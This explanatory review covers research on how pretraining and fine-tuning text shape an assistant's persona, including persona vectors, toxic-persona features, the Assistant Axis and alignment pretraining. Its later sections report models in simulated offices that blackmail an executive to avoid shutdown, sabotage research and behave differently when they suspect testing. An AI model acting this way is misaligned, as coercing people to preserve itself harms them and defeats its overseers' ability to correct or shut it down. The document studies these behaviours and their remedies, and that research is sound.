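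They then asked the model to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and giving emotional support. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike them. The figure was 43% after neutral stories and 36% without any stories. The difference extended to tasks the stories never mentioned. The model chose logic puzzles over finding comforting books and films 61% of the time after the first set of stories and 32% after the second.

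A model that had only learned to repeat phrases would not do this, since the training text contained no statement like "I would rather not do spreadsheets". The result also suggests that if the salesperson in a sales story visibly enjoys closing a deal, the Assistant might come to favour closing deals, as well as learning the pitch.

### Characters who resemble the Assistant

The stories in a real training set contain all sorts of people, so it matters whose habits the Assistant picks up. Cocola and colleagues tested this by mixing 4,000 stories about a helpful, polite character with 4,000 about a rival. When told not to do something, one character talked about bees and the other about crows. The researchers swapped the animals in another dataset, in case bees were easier to learn.

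The Assistant always favoured the helpful character's animal. When the rival was dismissive and unhelpful, the Assistant took up the helpful character's animal in about 50% of conversations and the rival's in about 10%. The researchers call this the *affinity effect*. A character's role mattered as well as their manner, because the rates were closer, at about 30% and 20%, when the rival was just as polite but was asking for help. The effect also appeared with GPT-4.1, and when the habits were talking like a pirate and like Shakespeare.

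The model had learned both characters' animals, however. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's animal appeared instead. In another test, the rival character was helpful but sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As prompts gave the Assistant more of these traits, the rival's animal appeared more often and the other almost disappeared.

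A base model behaved similarly. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories without any user or Assistant, then used sample dialogues to make it play either a helpful assistant or a bored, sarcastic man called Fred. The helpful assistant favoured the helpful characters' habits, while Fred favoured the habits of the dismissive and sarcastic characters. So the effect does not require post-training, although it was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

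Some resemblances that matter are hard to guess. In one set of stories, the helper wears a university sweatshirt or drinks from a university mug. The researchers left the university's name blank, then filled in either an elite one, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The only other difference between the two groups of helpers was the animal they talked about when the other person was confused, which was otters for one group and octopuses for the other. GPT-4.1 then talked about the elite group's animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%.

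Five variations with different animals or amounts of narration gave the same ordering, but the gap was as small as three percentage points. With Kimi-K2.6, the gap nearly disappeared at a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger.

Opinions also transferred: GPT-4.1 favoured putting future generations first in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when elite characters had argued for that view, and in 21.1% when they had argued for people alive today. Cocola and colleagues suggest that the Assistant may resemble graduates of elite universities because it is an expert in many technical subjects. When they asked ChatGPT where it would have gone to university, it often answered "MIT". The characters' credibility may not explain the transfer, since the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility made little difference to what a model came to believe.

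### Does this contradict persona selection?

Anthropic's theory explains emergent misalignment by what the Assistant itself does in training. Cocola and colleagues argue that their results may not fit the theory, because a story about other people is not direct evidence about the Assistant. Pretraining text is also unlikely to contain a character who answers prohibitions with facts about crows, which would leave no ready-made persona for training to select.

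One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning links a behaviour to the model's internal state just after the trigger appears in a story. If a chat later puts the model in a similar enough state, the same behaviour follows. The helper's earlier politeness is part of that state, which would explain why it affects the outcome.

Anthropic's theory is hard to defend by arguing that the stories are evidence about the Assistant because the Assistant wrote them. The same Assistant wrote about both the bees and the crows, so authorship cannot explain why one transferred better. The base model also learned from stories that no Assistant had written.

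A more convincing explanation is that fine-tuning, like pretraining, teaches the model what various people are like. After thousands of stories, the model has learned that helpful people talk about bees when someone forbids something. The Assistant is a helpful character, so it does the same. Anthropic already accepts that models can learn this way. It cites an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and then used German when playing Pangolin. It also recommends adding stories about admirable AIs to training text.

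Anthropic expects the Assistant to draw on AI characters in particular, because models learn early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. In preliminary experiments, however, Cocola and colleagues found that stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about humans. It would be odd if a detail such as a university mug affected transfer more than whether the character is an AI. Explaining this result would require specifying which resemblances between a character and the Assistant matter, which the theory does not yet do.

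The state-matching account has the same gap, because its only measure of "similar enough" is whether the behaviour transferred. The experiments are evidence against a narrow version of persona selection, in which training picks a character from a fixed set, but they are compatible with a looser version, in which the Assistant is a character that shares habits with similar characters.

### What this suggests about sales and service scripts

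Cocola and colleagues did not test genre scripts, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Like the Assistant, a support agent is polite, knowledgeable and there to answer questions. A good salesperson resembles the Assistant nearly as much, and a villain who makes threats resembles it much less. If the affinity effect holds for scripts, a soothing apology or an upsell should carry over to the Assistant more easily than a threat, even if all three are equally common in the training text. A developer who filtered out only the villains would then leave the more transferable scripts in place.

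The influence of fraudsters is harder to predict. One of the rival characters in the affinity experiments was a saboteur who sounded like a friendly expert. The Assistant picked up the saboteur's habit less often than the helpful character's, but generally more often than the dismissive character's when the researchers paired those two. The second result comes from a single training run per configuration, but it suggests that a courteous fraudster may influence the Assistant more than a rude but honest clerk. Hagglers do not try to help anyone, so their script should transfer less readily, at least until an operator tells the Assistant to bargain hard.

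The inference also goes beyond the evidence because a tracer is one habit with one trigger, while a script is a sequence of moves. A researcher could test sequences by writing stories in which a shop assistant and a con man both hear a customer say "I'll have to think about it". The shop assistant then mentions a lighthouse, quotes a proverb, asks for the customer's favourite number and recommends a walk. The con man makes four other pointless moves. Half of the datasets would swap the two sequences. Apart from these moves, the stories would differ only in the word for the character's occupation, like the stories with the university mugs.

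The researcher would then give the fine-tuned model ordinary requests for help, with nothing for sale, and have the user say the same words. If resemblance matters, the shop assistant's sequence should appear more often, and the con man's should replace it when a system prompt asks for a swindler. The order of the moves would matter as much as their number, because a model that mentions lighthouses and uses proverbs at random has learned individual habits without learning the sequence. Another dataset could put the same moves in a leaflet with no characters. If the moves transferred just as well from the leaflet, the resemblance between characters would not be needed to explain the transfer.

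## What carries these behaviours inside the network

*Story Imprinting* recorded what models wrote after fine-tuning. Other researchers have looked at the numbers inside a network while it writes and found that many character traits correspond to fairly simple patterns in those numbers.

### How a trait becomes a direction

As a model processes a token, each layer produces an *activation*, a list of often several thousand numbers. One can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If the points for flattering replies tend to lie on one side of the points for frank replies, the line from the frank group to the flattering group is a direction for flattery.

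Runjin Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and another model checks the replies. They average the activations over each set of replies and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation when the trait is present) − (mean activation when it is absent)

The result, v, is the *persona vector*. To measure how strongly a new reply with activation h shows the trait, one *projects* h onto v:

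projection = (h · v) / |v|

Here h · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v. To *steer* the model, one adds some amount a of the direction to the activation while the model is writing:

new h = h + a × v / |v|

A positive a strengthens the trait and a negative a weakens it.

If activations had only two numbers, and salesy replies averaged (5, 6) while plain ones averaged (2, 2), the persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

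| Reply | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average plain reply | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Average salesy reply | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| A new reply | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| The new reply, steered by +2 | (5.2, 4.6) | 6.8 |
| The new reply, steered by −2 | (2.8, 1.4) | 2.8 |

The new reply is 40% of the way from plain to salesy. Steering it by −2 along v makes it as plain as the average plain reply on this measure, without changing the components perpendicular to v at that layer.

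*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested a range of steering strengths and found that, as strength increased, traits generally became more visible up to a moderate strength and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent.

A vector with a simple name can also combine several components. According to Anthropic, Chen's "evil" vector breaks down into finer components for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are also active on pretraining text about those subjects. A "salesy" vector would presumably combine several too.

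### Adding a trait in order to keep it out

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during fine-tuning, a method the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as preventative steering. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it that trait, then stops adding it when training ends.

The numbers above help explain why this can work. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a projection of 7.8 and the model's replies are at 4.8. Ordinary training would change the weights to make up the difference of 3. If the developer supplies the 3 by steering, training puts much less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and the model should return to about 4.8 when the steering stops.

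Inoculation prompting follows the same reasoning but uses an instruction instead of a vector. Because a vector has no wording for a user's message to resemble, it might avoid some of the leaks that occur with inoculation. But a vector protects only against the trait it represents, so steering against salesiness in general might not stop a model from learning to end every answer with a teaser.

Steering can also encourage a behaviour. *VSPO* (2026) describes a method that steers a model during reinforcement learning so that it produces more varied replies for training to select from.

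### A feature shared by villains and misaligned assistants

Chen's method requires a researcher to name the trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a method that can suggest traits nobody had thought of. They studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice, which also causes emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues mainly used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called *features*, chosen from a very large set. They trained theirs on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning, steered GPT-4o with each, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

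They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In a collection of web text, the passages that activated the feature most strongly were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters.

A model that had learned to give bad advice about cars was using a feature that also responds to villains' speech. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which behavioural tests still found no misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four openly available models.

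This is good evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a feature the model already had. It is weaker evidence about which documents the model learned the feature from, since a feature can respond to villains' quotations without having been learned from them.

The other nine features are more relevant to genre. Several sound more like types of writing than characters: satirical bad advice, sarcastic fan fiction, scathing reviews, first-person narrative. Wang and colleagues observe that many of the ten stay active over long stretches of a document and don't depend on particular words. A model would need features like these to keep track of the kind of document it was continuing.

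These features also seem to affect what the model does. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did produce errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature than models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers. They may have learned to write satire rather than become villains. Wang and colleagues prefer to call the main sarcasm features personas, because in chat data the features respond most strongly to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. The two readings are compatible, since satire usually has a sarcastic narrator.

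### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were at one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was close to the consultants' end.

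They then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the mean activation of the Assistant's ordinary replies minus the mean over all the roles, a subtraction like Chen's. Steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When playing an economist, Qwen normally identified itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it gave its birthplace as São Paulo.

The axis also affects what base models write. Lu and colleagues extracted it from two finished assistants, added it to the activations of the matching base models, and gave them openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to inherit much of its character from helpful human professionals and to acquire the idea of being an AI later. This fits the finding that the Assistant picks up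 habits most readily from helpful characters. It could still pick up a sales habit from these professionals, because consultants and coaches presumably write a good deal of web text to advertise themselves.

### Conversations that push a model away from the Assistant

To see whether models leave this position by themselves, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy or focused on the AI's own nature moved them steadily away.

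The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the model in its usual character, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. A question about heart valve replacement is a plain request for information, so ChatGPT was probably well within its usual character when it offered to list famous patients. Drift doesn't look like a good explanation for that kind of teaser.

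Drift is a better explanation for some stranger behaviour. In one experiment, models whose first reply was further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question next, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine how harmful the answers are, because the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant and the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also tried *activation capping*, which adds just enough of the axis to raise a reply's projection to a set floor whenever it falls below it. This cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

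In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe what may be a related change in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They found two features that separate immersed storytelling from the Assistant's usual detachment. One was active in nearly all the stories but in only 4.3% of the Assistant's ordinary replies. The rate rose to 23% for one set of messages expressing stress and 16% for one set expressing anger. In such cases the Assistant sometimes wrote stage directions or took on a theatrical tone. The users' emotional messages apparently made the model switch to a different kind of text, although nobody had asked for a story.

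### When trait directions appear in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona vectors in 17 publicly released copies of OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), rudeness and humour.

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description to continue. In one version, a man called Alex means to cause harm, and in another he has strong ethics. Both end with an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The researchers used a judge model to keep only the continuations that were coherent and showed the intended trait, then subtracted one average from the other, as Chen had done.

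Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion of roughly 6 trillion tokens. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent sentences. After 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model suggested that Alex would deal with business competitors by making things "that nobody else could produce". With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

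The researchers also steered with random directions, and with vectors built from the same continuations with the labels shuffled, to check whether any push of the same size would do as much. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. The traits emerged at different points in training. Evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

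The directions also kept changing. At first, their cosine similarity to the final versions was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to 0.

### Description, dialogue and story

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then tested whether the kind of text matters. For the evil trait, they extracted one vector from descriptions of Alex, one from short dialogues in which he speaks, and one from stories. They tried each vector on all three kinds of text. Without steering, the average evil score was below 2 out of 100, and steering raised it by the following amounts:

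| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every increase except the one from dialogues to stories was statistically significant. A vector from stories can therefore make a character in a dialogue more evil, which is the kind of transfer that *Story Imprinting* found in behaviour. The ranking of the sources is uncertain, because a different judge model ranked dialogues first on average.

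The three vectors were far from identical, with cosine similarities below 0.5. This is surprising, because each comes from subtracting good replies from evil ones in the same format, which should remove most of what is specific to the format. Steering with the vectors also produced different kinds of evil. The dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of an ideal and very little cruelty for pleasure. The model may represent a trait somewhat differently in different kinds of text. However, the example texts differed in more than format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of genre.

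### Do the early vectors still work on the finished assistant?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". Vectors taken from OLMo early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, and those taken later in pretraining generally had more effect. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the rudeness vector, probably because its example replies are polite. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of replies with one marked as better, weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

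Results from a second model, Apertus-8B, were mostly similar. But evil vectors taken before the model had trained on about 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so an early direction doesn't always remain usable.

These experiments show that a model can represent sycophancy long before anyone trains it as an assistant. They don't show that it will be sycophantic unprompted, since the researchers first had to describe a sycophantic man and later had to change the activations directly. The researchers also didn't vary the pretraining text, so the experiments don't show which documents the directions came from.

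### From a trait to a sequence of moves

A sales letter needs credentials first, then an offer, then a deadline. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it pushes the opening and the ending in the same direction. Averaging activations over a whole reply also loses most of the information about order. A reply that apologises and then makes an offer could have nearly the same average activation as one that makes the offer first.

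A single direction could still set off a script. Suppose one direction represents "this is sales copy". Pushing the network's activations along it would have the same effect as a salesy cue in the text, and the model would then make the usual sales moves. The direction would trigger the sequence, which would be stored elsewhere in the network.

Researchers have found directions in activation space for some kinds of text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged activations over a set of texts, subtracted the average for training text in general, and used the result to steer stories towards a chosen genre. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looks for features of informal language that work across several languages, by comparing slang and literal uses of the same words. No published study appears to examine a feature for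 sales copy or the service apology, or to test whether activating such a feature also produces the genre's usual moves.

The closest work on service language is by Danilov and colleagues, who found features for several individual moves. Strengthening one feature made the model ask repeatedly whether it could help. Strengthening others made it comfort the user, say that it was available or invite questions. Hotel managers use similar moves when they answer complaints. Danilov and colleagues studied a finished assistant, so their experiment doesn't show that the moves had their own features before post-training. It also doesn't show that the features become active in any particular order.

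The comforting feature was active in at least 99.5% of replies, whether the model was playing the Assistant, a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog. Such features were almost inactive when the model wrote a story. Danilov and colleagues conclude that every role-play character keeps a core of the Assistant. The behaviours might instead belong to chat as a genre, whoever is speaking. The users' messages were also full of emotion, so comforting them was an obvious response.

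The most relevant work on order is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which uses *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. At each turn of a conversation, the probes estimated which persuasion strategy was in use and whether the other person had been persuaded. Persuasion succeeded in the last turn or two of artificial conversations, but peaked around the middle of human ones. Activations therefore contain some information about how far a persuasive exchange has got, but a probe can't show whether the model uses that information to choose its next move.

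Lu and colleagues found that the main directions that distinguish one role from another accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. They think much of the rest concerns the content and syntax of the reply. The remaining variation could easily reflect a script's current stage too.

### The bias towards what is easy to find

Anthropic points out that this line of evidence may be biased, because representations that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it builds during post-training. Researchers would then mostly find the inherited ones.

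The methods make this more likely. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the important features to form during pretraining, and they interpreted those features partly by reading web text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors from base models and tested them on the assistant, which can show what survived post-training but not what post-training added. Persona vectors also start from a trait someone has already described, and English has no common word for the habit of ending each answer by holding something back.

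Failing to find a direction is weak evidence that a model lacks one. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard method produced no vector, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. If reward training created a new mechanism for ChatGPT's teaser habit, the standard method could easily miss it. It might still find a salesman-like direction left over from pretraining, which a researcher could mistake for the cause of the habit.

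## What happens when the pretraining text is changed

The fourth way to check where a habit came from is to change the pretraining text and train the model again. Researchers have mostly done this with text about dangerous AI. In these stories, people typically build an intelligent machine that develops a goal of its own, and when they try to switch it off, it deceives or attacks them to stay on. Unlike a sales letter or a hotel's apology, these stories have an AI as a character, so a model might treat them as information about how the Assistant behaves.

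Claude named making paperclips as its secret goal after Anthropic had begun the sentence for it. This looks like a trace of this genre, because Anthropic finds it "extremely implausible" that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. Paperclips are also unusually easy to recognise as a sign of the genre, since they go back to a 2003 thought experiment.

But paperclips were not Claude's usual answer. *What secret goals does Claude think it has* describes a repeat of the test with 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Paperclips came up in 13% of Opus 4's answers and 18% of Opus 4.5's. Many of the other answers were jokes, including one about summoning the Elder Gods. Opus 4.5 also took back what it had written 58% of the time, compared with 4% for Opus 4. Claude evidently knows the stereotype, but giving it half a sentence about a secret goal to complete more or less prompts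 a stereotyped answer.

### Pretraining with good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining text and compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They trained each version on about 550 billion tokens, including midtraining, and a full run cost about $35,000.

The researchers trained the first version on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of forbidden terms to remove most documents about AI, along with stories about other intelligent machines and creatures that turn on people. This removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. They trained the other two versions on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices. The AIs choose the harmful action in one set of documents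 and the good one in the other. The documents are written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

The last two versions make a particularly good comparison because they were trained on similar amounts of similar text, and the main difference is what the AIs in that text do.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a harmful and a harmless option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to them. All four versions went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

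The table gives the share of questions on which each version chose the harmful option. The post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
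| Harmful AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text had by far the largest effect, cutting the base model's score from 45% to 9%. Removing text about AI helped much less. After post-training, the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained with the added examples shrank from about 36 percentage points to 24, mostly because the ordinary model had improved.

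The extra documents about harmful AIs made the base model behave slightly worse on the matched questions and no worse on the others. Yet after post-training, that model behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many examples of bad behaviour may give post-training a clearer target.

This only happened when the documents were spread over the whole of pretraining. When they were added during midtraining or just after it, the base models chose the harmful option on the matched questions 67% and 74% of the time, respectively. Post-training brought both down to about 42%, still well above the ordinary model's rate. So adding text about a behaviour can make the finished assistant show more or less of it, depending on when the text is added.

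### What the multiple-choice test can show

A model that picked options at random would score 50%, so the ordinary base model's 45% is weak evidence of bad character. The ordinary base model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position. Since the researchers asked every question in both orders, a model that always chose the first option would also score 50%. Part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models may therefore reflect how they handled the format. The scores of 9% and 74% are too far from 50% for this to explain them.

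A more serious problem is that the synthetic documents closely resemble the test. They describe AIs in the same situations as the matched questions and explain the AIs' choices. The improvement extended to the held-back questions, but these came from textbooks on AI safety and dealt with similar dangers.

Tice and colleagues also tried ordinary fiction about good AIs, which had far less effect. They added AI characters to out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion on his travels. They think stories may have less influence because most of the words describe plot and scenery. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that text spelling out what AIs do in a certain kind of situation changes what a model chooses when a question puts it in that situation. It is weaker evidence about the influence of novels and films.

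The models' broader character changed little. On a questionnaire covering the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, the base models scored similarly. Post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits, such as Machiavellianism. This looks more like learning what an AI does in a particular predicament than acquiring a new personality.

The good examples also did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. All four versions became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. But further training on harmless programming and multiple-choice tasks did not undo the benefit of the good examples.

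Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which commercial developers use heavily. Their models were also too small to work as agents, so the test measures which action a model picks from a list, not whether it would carry it out.

### Early text and late text

Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked nearly as well when a model read them only in the last 1% of its training. After post-training, that model chose the harmful option 9.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the model that had read them throughout. This would let developers adjust an existing base model without starting again.

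*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections into existing documents instead of writing new documents about AI. Another model read each document up to a random point, along with a written set of values called a constitution, and then wrote a reflection on what it had read. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. Each one followed the same marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat, so the model being trained could learn during pretraining which values the text after that marker expresses.

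About a tenth of the documents received a reflection. These documents included everything that a classifier had rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the voice would not appear only alongside harmful text. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training text.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, in five versions:

- no reflections
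- no reflections, and no training on the harmful documents
- reflections throughout pretraining
- reflections only in midtraining
- reflections in both

All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations. The late version was trained on exactly the same text as the early one, in a different order. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of timing better than the experiment by Tice and colleagues, whose late versions were also trained on much less synthetic text.

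Early reflections improved the models' values most. Models that had read them throughout followed the constitution better and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas not covered in training. When asked to choose between values, they put truthfulness and justice first, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. Reflections that came only in midtraining did not improve choices in the dilemmas. Early reflections beat late ones on these dilemmas by about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 for the larger one.

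Late reflections were enough for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They worked better for this than early reflections alone.

The two studies' results on timing may differ because the models were taught different things. The documents about AIs in high-stakes situations nearly supplied the answers to the test, and a model may be able to learn answers late in training. It may need much longer to learn a general set of priorities and apply them to new dilemmas.

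Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the example conversations in post-training didn't match the voice in the reflections. They call the matching step *persona binding*. If it works the same way for unwanted habits, a routine common in pretraining text might not appear in the Assistant's behavior until some resemblance in post-training links the Assistant to that text.

### Claude and the executive's affair

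The best-known attempt to trace an assistant's misconduct to a genre concerns blackmail. In 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies in simulated offices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the most famous scenario. An AI monitoring the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the AI down and is having an affair.

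Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates are a poor guide to how often it would happen in practice, because the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and Anthropic says it has not seen such blackmail in real use.

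In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out three explanations they had considered:

1. Training on how to behave had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Blackmail was a side effect of other training, such as the training that makes the model more capable.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

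They now think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no software tools. The training didn't cover situations where an AI reads a company's email and acts on its own. They propose that Claude took the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as such stories usually go. In terms of the earlier formula, the context made that kind of document likely, and safety training had done little to change what came next.

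### The evidence for a gap

In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than the model's representation of AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved at quite a high rate when the AI was named Claude, so slipping out of character can't be the whole explanation.

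A second piece of evidence is that the behaviour appears early in training. A model that had been pretrained and then only lightly fine-tuned on general chats blackmailed in more than 60% of runs. This is close to the third check on where a habit came from, namely whether it appears without post-training that favours it. However, the chats came from one of Anthropic's own reinforcement learning runs, so the model might have picked up some habits from them.

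Kutasov and colleagues then trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning and found that it behaved better as training went on, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The result is weaker evidence against the second, because the tasks all concerned avoiding harm. If the pressure to finish difficult technical tasks had taught Claude to be ruthless, the experiment would probably not have shown it.

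Changing the format of the safety training also helped. The researchers added descriptions of software tools that were useless for the task to ordinary training chats, but left the user's request unchanged. These descriptions, together with more varied instructions, made the model improve somewhat faster on the office scenarios. This fits the idea that the original training had failed to carry over from chats to tool use.

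### Which remedies worked

Training Claude on thousands of similar temptations, using only replies in which it resisted, had surprisingly little effect. Replies that also discussed the ethics of the choice worked much better, even though Claude resisted in both sets of replies.

| Training added | What the test measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting similar temptations | Average of three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
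| Resisting them and discussing the ethics | Average of three scenarios | 22% | 3% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | Average of three scenarios | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's values, with stories about good AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The three scenarios were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The last row comes from a different experiment with a higher starting rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

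The advice in the third row is the most impressive remedy because it looks so unlike the test. The user faces the dilemma, such as whether to let an automated system cut off parts of a power grid without asking anyone, and Claude only gives an opinion. The advice took 3 million tokens, 28 times less text than the researchers had needed to get a similar result from the temptations. Its quality was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

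The documents and stories are more relevant to pretraining because they resemble pretraining text. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In an early experiment, 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct considerably. Later stories described what the AI was thinking and feeling as it set boundaries or coped with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these made misconduct 1.3 to 3 times rarer than with the other documents alone. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

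Fiction worked for Anthropic, though it had failed for Tice and colleagues. This may be because Anthropic's models were much more capable, or because its stories gave the AI's reasons. The tests may also explain the difference. Anthropic tested its models in a simulated office with an affair and a looming shutdown, which is much more like a story than the multiple-choice questions Tice and colleagues used.

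### What a perfect score means

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score of zero on the blackmail test. According to a footnote, however, Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly above zero, and the results for more recent models may be unreliable because information about the test had entered their pretraining text. The test has itself become a well-known story about dangerous AI.

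Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic at first declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5. It explained, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that the model's outputs had often mentioned being tested, so its behaviour might not be representative.

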